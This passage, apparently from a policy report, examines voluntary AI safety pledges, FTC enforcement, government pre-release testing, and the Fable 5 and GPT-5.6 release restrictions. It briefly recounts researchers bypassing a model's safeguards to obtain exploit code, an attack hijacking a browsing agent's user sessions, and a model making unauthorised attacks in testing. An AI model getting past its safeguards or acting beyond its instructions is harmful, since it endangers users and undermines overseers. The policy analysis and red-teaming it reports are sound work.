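- **Can legislatures act competently and in time?** The case for legislation assumes that they can, at least well enough to set limits and give an agency power to enforce them. The case for negotiating first assumes that an early law would probably be a bad one. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He meant it as an objection to freezing state law for that long, but it applies equally to a Congress that takes three years to pass a bill.

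## Do pledges and memoranda bind the companies?

Leading AI developers have signed three broad safety pledges since 2023. The first came from the Biden White House in July 2023, the second from an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the third is the White House accord of September 2026. No court would enforce any of them as a contract, and none includes a penalty. Companies can still keep their promises, but the three texts differ a lot in how easily an outsider could tell whether they have.

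### Three pledges compared

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it | The Biden White House, in talks with the companies | The British and South Korean governments, with the companies | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, with help from Nvidia's chief executive and officials |
| Who signed | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Six companies and President Trump |
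| Main promises | Test models before release, protect them from theft, share information about risks, report publicly | Set limits on risk, publish a safety framework, stop if safeguards can't keep a model within the limits | Monitor models, check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, put a board committee in charge |
| By when | At once, with no completion dates | Frameworks due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | No dates in the text; the White House announced some in December |
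| Who checks | Nobody | No appointed body; companies promise openness, with exceptions for security and trade secrets | An auditor that each company picks, and the company's own board |
| What follows a breach | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The 2023 text is the broadest. Companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find flaws, a practice called red-teaming. They promised to share information about dangers with each other and with governments, and to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. The other promises concerned rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what models can and can't do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as detecting cancer.

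Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any others then on the market, so a company training a slightly weaker model had promised nothing about it. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, so the pledge formally remained in effect after Biden's executive order on AI was revoked.

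The Seoul text is the only one of the three in which companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risk below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and may take almost any relevant factor into account when it does.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and the parliamentarians could do little beyond writing the letter.

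The 2026 accord grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and another guest at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) identifies the guest as Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape the text before the White House lunch. A leading executive in the regulated industry therefore drafted the terms after speaking with the leader of the House, which could have drafted legislation instead.

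The accord's text, most of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, gives some detail on the four layers of control. The monitoring covers a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. The internal team that checks the monitoring must also see that the company fixes any problems. An independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company deals with their findings.

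This is a sensible chain of control, similar to the one banks use for financial risk. Neither earlier pledge provided for an outside audit of a company's whole system of controls. But the four layers leave out the 2023 promises to report publicly, share information with governments and protect model weights, and they have no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or set a testing method. The auditor's findings go to the company's board. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who would oversee him.

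Microsoft and Amazon signed both earlier pledges but not the new one, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. The heads of AMD and Palantir also attended without signing, according to the Hindustan Times. xAI, which never signed the 2023 commitments, signed the new pledge.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the accord's first dates, which officials announced when they met the signatories on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance. These dates make the accord much easier to check than it was in September. However, the auditors will start work up to a month before there are any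 standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves.

### The British memoranda

The UK government has preferred to deal with developers one at a time. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind in December. It published the texts, which are only a few pages long and mostly concern economic opportunities. The government wants to use the companies' models in public services and attract investment in research and data centres, and the companies want customers and a welcoming country to build in.

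On safety, the memoranda build on work the companies were already doing with UK AISI. Anthropic agreed to keep working with the institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI. OpenAI agreed to develop a programme for sharing technical information with it on the same subjects. Google DeepMind made a separate research agreement with the institute that includes work on how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of problems. None of the three memoranda sets a maximum level of risk for a company or lets a minister delay a release.

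They also have no legal force. An agreement becomes a contract in English law only if the parties intend it to be legally binding, and these parties did not. If OpenAI stopped sharing information, the government could complain or buy its software elsewhere, but it couldn't sue. Parliament had no formal part either, because although ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament before ratifying it, a memorandum with a company isn't a treaty.

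Memoranda can have some effect. Wang and colleagues found that only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had kept their 2023 promise to share non-public information with governments. They credited both for memoranda that gave the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, direct access to the companies' models. These specific agreements with a named agency gave some content to a promise that 14 other companies had left vague. The British texts have a weakness, because each makes the government both a promoter of the company's products and a partner in examining their risks. A minister who has just announced a company's investment in Britain has a reason to avoid a dispute with it over safety.

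### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether companies keep such pledges. They divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the commitments, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers, working separately, scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

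The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each had 67%, Nvidia had 50%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none of them met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed about 21%. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme for detecting insiders who might steal or leak a model.

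The best results are somewhat less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%, still the highest average for any commitment. Every company reported on what its models can do, which is unsurprising because this also helps sell them. None earned the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology.

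These scores measure published evidence rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. Withholding security details could even be wise, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. However, at least one company met each security indicator, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much danger.

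The method can also produce scores that are too high. The researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves and used no press reports, leaks or outside analyses. They gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other behaviour worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%. Nobody outside the companies can tell which, and that is a serious defect in a public promise, whatever the companies were doing in private.

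Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledge for much of this. The White House created no way to monitor it, and some of the wording, such as "advance privacy", is too loose to test. They recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business, and come with public proof, such as a report six months later on what each company has done. The 2026 accord is more precise than its predecessor about who inside a company should be responsible, but it does worse on public proof because none of its four layers requires a company to publish a document.

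### How a company changes its own promise

A company can escape a pledge it wrote itself by revising the pledge instead of breaking it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most important example, because Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other leading developer had a safety framework, and because it made a clear promise. If the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards were adequate.

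Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least cautious of its rivals would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would encourage governments to act, but the federal government had moved the other way. Finally, it thought that one company alone could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security good enough to keep out a hostile state.

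Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. This benefits outsiders, who will probably learn more than they did under the earlier versions. But a risk report doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, and Anthropic removed the clause that would have been hardest for it to keep.

Anthropic's reasoning is hard to dismiss. It is the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described, from the position of a company inside it. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in its 2025 framework, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly. But if the argument is right, it is a strong reason not to rely on each company's separate promises, because a pledge to stop that lapses when competitors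 continue will lapse under the conditions that make it necessary.

In Seoul in 2024, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. On a plain reading, Anthropic has weakened that promise by allowing itself to go ahead because its rivals are doing so. Anthropic could reply that it may define the thresholds under the Seoul text, and that what other companies have already released affects how much extra risk its own model creates. Both readings are reasonable, and, as with Google's model card, no one has the job of choosing between them.

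### When a broken pledge becomes deception

The most direct way a voluntary promise can become binding under federal law is through enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

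Suppose one of the accord's signatories tells customers in February 2027 that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, when it has not hired one. A hospital or bank choosing between suppliers might well rely on this false statement. The accord would help the FTC, because its stated reasons for the four layers include giving customers confidence in the technology. A signatory could therefore hardly claim that customers don't care about the layers.

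A broken promise to pause would be a harder case, because a company that fails to do what it predicted or intended has not necessarily lied. The FTC would want evidence that the company never meant to keep its promise, or that it kept advertising the promise after it stopped following it. The agency would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and many people who pay for a chatbot have never heard of a safety framework. Vague wording makes deception harder to prove. A company that said it "will aim" to hold a board review by January 31 has not obviously deceived anyone if the directors meet in March.

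Openly changing a policy is generally safer for the company than quietly ignoring it. The FTC set a limit on this in a 2004 privacy case against Gateway Learning. Gateway had told customers that it would not share their personal information, then rewrote its policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected. The FTC treated this as unfair. The precedent protects people who handed something over in reliance on the old terms, but it would do much less for a member of the public who was counting on Anthropic to pause.

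An FTC case usually begins with civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. If the commissioners have reason to believe that a company broke the law, they can bring a case before the agency's own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. Most companies settle and accept an order, which often lasts 20 years. Such an order can require regular outside assessments, so it could make the accord's voluntary audit compulsory for that company. In some cases the FTC has gone further, as in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models built with photos from users it had misled.

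The FTC has more difficulty obtaining money. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) correctly mentioned that the agency's investigations can end in civil penalties, but the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception unless a more specific rule also applies. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also stopped it from using its injunction power to recover customers' money, leaving a slower route that requires proof of dishonest or fraudulent conduct. The large penalties come when a company violates an order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaching it. A seven-year gap is long in AI, where a developer may replace its leading model several times in a year.

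The FTC's inquiry into AI companies is at an early stage. A senior official disclosed it on September 30, the day after the White House lunch. On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what happened internally, as it would to build a deception case.

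On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. It had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI by November 4, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that the investigation could bring substantial costs and force changes to the design of its models.

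The states may get an answer from a court first. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A ruling against OpenAI would make developers more careful about their safety claims, but because the case concerns statements about a product, it wouldn't settle whether a general pledge to a government counts as a claim to customers.

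FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy. The administration that accepted the companies' voluntary promises would therefore also decide whether to prosecute them for breaking those promises. Ferguson has taken a fairly hard line so far. According to Infobae, he thinks that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that logs from the recent incidents show systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. A different chair could be more lenient without any change in the law.

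Even vigorous FTC enforcement can't substitute for a safety statute. Deception law punishes companies for saying one thing and doing another, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less. A developer that never claimed to test for biological weapons risks could not face a deception case for failing to do so. The FTC could argue that the failure was unfair, but it would have to show that the failure caused, or was likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh. That is difficult to prove about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

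### What developers did without a legal duty

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to safety work that companies did before any law required it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, before the main duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act began to apply in August 2025 and California's act came into force in 2026. Developers also created teams to test whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and gave government evaluators access to unreleased models. Companies had already shown that they could do much of what legislators now want to make compulsory.

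The compliance study partly supports this reply. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten signatories. The Forum's members include the developers whose models matter most for severe risks. The average of 53% across all 16 signatories, which include software firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, therefore understates the leading developers' compliance.

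It is less clear that the pledges caused the good behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, the White House mostly recorded what careful companies were already doing, and had less influence on the companies it most needed to change.

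The Seoul commitments are better evidence that a pledge can change behaviour. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. These companies had very different attitudes to AI risk, so the shared timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. METR, the evaluation organisation, later found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. That is a respectable number for an unenforceable pledge, though the other eight faced no penalty.

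The Seoul deadline worked because publishing a document took little effort and anyone could see whether a company had done it on time. Promises to protect model weights are harder to keep and to check, and companies have shown much less progress on them. The promise to pause was potentially the most burdensome, and Anthropic withdrew it before having to stop a leading model. OpenAI did pause parts of its work in 2026, so companies will sometimes make large sacrifices voluntarily, but it decided for itself how long the pauses should last.

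The accord sets deadlines in December, and deadlines were the part of the Seoul approach that worked. Reporters can easily check whether six companies have named an auditor by December 31, but they will find it much harder to learn what the auditor told the board and whether the board acted on it.

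## Does government testing give the state a say over release?

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a developer from releasing a model. They can find dangers before a launch and tell the developer, which then decides what to do. In June 2026 the US government restricted two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 through export control law and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 through an informal request. Neither restriction was based on a right in a testing agreement.

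### What a developer agrees to

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. It was to receive their major new models before and after public release and suggest safety improvements. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five, none of which Congress voted on.

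Much of what outsiders know about the testing comes from that announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers give CAISI access to models before public release. They often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see how much a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, if somebody got past its refusals. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through an interagency task force. Some of the work can happen on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

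If CAISI finds a danger, the developer can fix it, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements". It says the agreements are also meant to provide a clear view of international competition in AI, so a test can be useful to the government even if the product doesn't change. Officials who see the results may work for agencies that do have legal powers over the company, and developers presumably know this.

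UK AISI likewise has no statutory power to demand a model or delay a launch, but it has obtained good access by asking. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the institute joined US officials, private testers and Anthropic's own staff in trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Together they spent thousands of hours on this, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The European Commission has more power because the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and fine a developer that refuses.

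### Findings before and after a launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf, on July 17, 2025. It had given CAISI early access to learn how the system worked, but CAISI carried out its attacks on the released product. By OpenAI's account, CAISI found two security flaws that, combined with a way of misleading the agent, could let an attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them, and they were made public on September 12. Because CAISI found the flaws after the release, the finding could not have changed it. But the finding made the product safer, and it shows that a government tester can find serious problems that the developer missed.

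UK AISI's finding about unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra could have changed the model's release. The institute tested a version of the model before OpenAI began the rollout on September 3, 2026, but the result became public only in late September, more than three weeks later. Because UK AISI had no veto, OpenAI could decide for itself whether the safeguards missing from the test were enough to deal with the problem, without having to convince the institute.

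But a veto would rely on tests that are not very good yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to get results that mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that accuracy gets worse as testers move from a single model to systems of several interacting agents. A tester with a veto would therefore sometimes block a safe model and sometimes give official approval to a dangerous one. These errors are a good reason to let a developer answer a bad result with more evidence, but they don't justify letting the developer judge that evidence as well.

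Developers have offered to let testers in earlier. In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Unlike testers who receive a model shortly before launch, these evaluators might see it during training and watch how staff react to bad results. But NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies, possible conflicts of interest, and no uniform rules to correct either. METR and Redwood Research experienced a mild version of this at OpenAI, whose patches they had not verified. Embedded evaluators are also private parties, so they give the state no more influence over a release unless they report to a public body.

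### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The administration nearly went beyond testing by agreement. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to its Mythos model, which was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Officials then debated whether new models should need government approval, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. By late May they had settled on a voluntary scheme. Trump was due to sign it, but cancelled at the last minute because he disliked parts of it and worried about competition with China. He signed a slightly different version on June 2.

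The scheme is in Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
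3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
5. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for any new model.

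The order includes no procedure for responding to a bad test result. It covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or a model's tendency to act outside its instructions. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply. The window comes before release to trusted partners, not before public release as several news reports described it, so the government might see a model well over a month before the public does.

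Most of the bargaining was about those 30 days. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the May draft had allowed up to 90 and that companies wanted 14. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, notes only one other significant difference between the draft and the final text, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had warned Trump that the earlier version would slow innovation. He called the shorter window "a game changer" because developers could comply "without delaying new model releases", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all praised the result. The shorter window makes sense as a way to get companies to take part, but it also means that, before the scheme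 had started, the government gave up most of its chance to slow a launch.

The order gave agencies 60 days to turn Section 3 into a working framework and told them to design it "with AI developers". Officials said they had finished by August 1, and the White House briefed companies on August 4. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details on the morning of the briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Anthropic, at least, had spent weeks discussing the general approach with officials.

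The framework's requirements are mostly unknown because the White House has kept it confidential. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose when companies would start using it. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* said that developers were to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and cited a Politico report that cheaper models would be exempt. There is no public list of participants, but Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

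The Semafor columnist defended the secrecy by arguing that there is little to hide. He thinks nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start in preparing for new cyber capabilities. If he is right, people who expected the framework to work as a safety check on releases misunderstood it.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence. On June 9, Anthropic had released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners working on cyber defence could use it.

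On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to block every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from both versions, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. As written, the order would also have shut out the British staff of UK AISI, who had helped test the safeguards.

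The government acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused; *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that all eight could write the same demonstration.

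Independent testing should be able to settle a disagreement like this. US officials had worked with Anthropic to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but the report that alarmed the government came from a private company. CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers were less worried about the model than their own department was.

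The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which let the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment a new rule would normally need. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called their use to restrict access to an AI model unprecedented.

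Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two main doubts about the letter. First, the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country, but the regulation it cited covers military-intelligence users and uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Second, a user who sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer may not have received an export. Giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, but the technology here is the model's weights, which stay on the provider's computers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

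The department could answer that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that an answer containing the information needed for a cyberattack is itself controlled technology. He found the legal framework plausible on its face. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23.

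The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. It had also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic says these include earlier government access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this built on what the company already did. Still, the suspension probably did more than the June order to expand the government's access to Anthropic's models, at least in the short term.

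### Whether influence can do the work of a veto

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that a government doesn't need a veto to influence a release. OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to a small group of partners while the administration worked on its testing framework. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model in advance. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released the model to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said this wasn't how it preferred to release models. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after technical testing and talks between officials and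 company executives.

The government delayed a major product by about two weeks and had a say in who could use it first. It needed no new law or hearing to do this, and it could relax the restriction as soon as the tests were done. A statutory regulator would have had to follow a procedure, and OpenAI could have challenged its decision in court. The order's voluntary framework could work in a similar way. In an analysis published by Mondaq, a law firm expects participation to become close to compulsory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks damaging its reputation and attracting the attention of national security officials.

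Fable 5 is a difficult case for this argument. If Sacks's account is correct, the government first tried a request, which failed because Anthropic disagreed about the facts. The government then had to turn to a legal power designed for a different purpose. Even if the export rules cover remote access, they target foreigners, and they affected American users only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that can verify its users' nationality could comply with the same letter and keep selling the model to Americans.

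The episode also affects what can be concluded from the GPT-5.6 case. OpenAI agreed to the White House's request about two weeks after the government had forced its main rival, Anthropic, to withdraw a product. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. Perhaps OpenAI would have agreed anyway, since it had been cooperating for weeks and expected only a short delay. But the request most likely worked partly because the government had just shown that it could do something worse. Informal influence of this kind is therefore not really an alternative to legal power.

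It is also least useful for models whose weights are published, where a mistake would be hardest to undo. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers it controlled or rented. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the state cannot get them back with a request or a letter. The state would need its say over such a model before release, but under the June order it sees a model early only if the developer chooses to show it.

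The government's influence over release can also be unfair. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Defense Secretary Hegseth, whose department was still in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that the Commerce Department acted out of spite, and its worry about the bypass may have been sincere. But without published criteria, Anthropic could not show that it had met the standard, nor could the government show that it was treating rivals alike. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* criticizes the August framework for the same reason, and warns that a secret scheme could become as restrictive as licensing and invite suspicions of cronyism.

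On the day of the suspension, Anthropic repeated its view that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A company's support for a power that might be used on its competitors deserves some suspicion, but Anthropic still supported it after just losing its newest product. Congress has considered bills for mandatory review, but none was in force when the government had to decide about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

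Officials have not agreed on how to describe their own role. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that when the controls on Fable 5 ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model. About a week later, a White House official told Axios that the administration had not approved or cleared GPT-5.6, because OpenAI didn't need permission (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). Both statements may be legally correct, since only Anthropic had received a letter. But a developer preparing its next launch could not tell from either statement whether it would receive one too.

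## Who decides how governments may use the models?

Governments also buy frontier models and may want to use them in ways the developer forbids. In February 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, blacklisted Anthropic over its bans on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Two federal courts have since issued opposite rulings on the blacklisting.

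### The case for each side

Anthropic claims that a supplier may refuse uses it thinks dangerous. Its reasons appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute. One is that language models make mistakes nobody can fully predict, the company that trained a model knows its weaknesses best, and a mistake by an autonomous weapon can kill the wrong people.

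The other reason is that surveillance law developed when watching people took a lot of work. An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records about Americans that its staff could never read, and a model could turn them into a profile of each person. A promise to stay within the law therefore protects people less than it seems to. A supplier that states its limits openly deceives nobody, and a customer who dislikes them can buy elsewhere.

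The government claims that elected officials must decide how to use the tools they buy. Voters can remove a government that wages war badly but have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Commanders also need to know beforehand that a system will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack has little time to wait for a company's approval. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

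The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said he had plenty of other suppliers. Neither disputed that the department could decline to buy. They disagreed about whether Anthropic could keep its limits on a model the department already relied on, and about what the department could do to a company that refused.

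The government's argument from elections is a good reason not to let a company make the final decision, but a weaker reason to leave that decision to the department, because voters also elect Congress, which could set the limits itself.

### How the form of contract affects enforcement

A limit on use has little effect if nobody can enforce it. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that enforceability depends heavily on the kind of agreement.

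Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses on changes, disputes and termination. The government can order changes to the work and can end the contract for its own convenience. A supplier that thinks the government has broken the contract usually has to keep working and file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. A government contracting officer rules on the claim, and the supplier can appeal to a board or a court. A supplier that wins its claim normally receives money.

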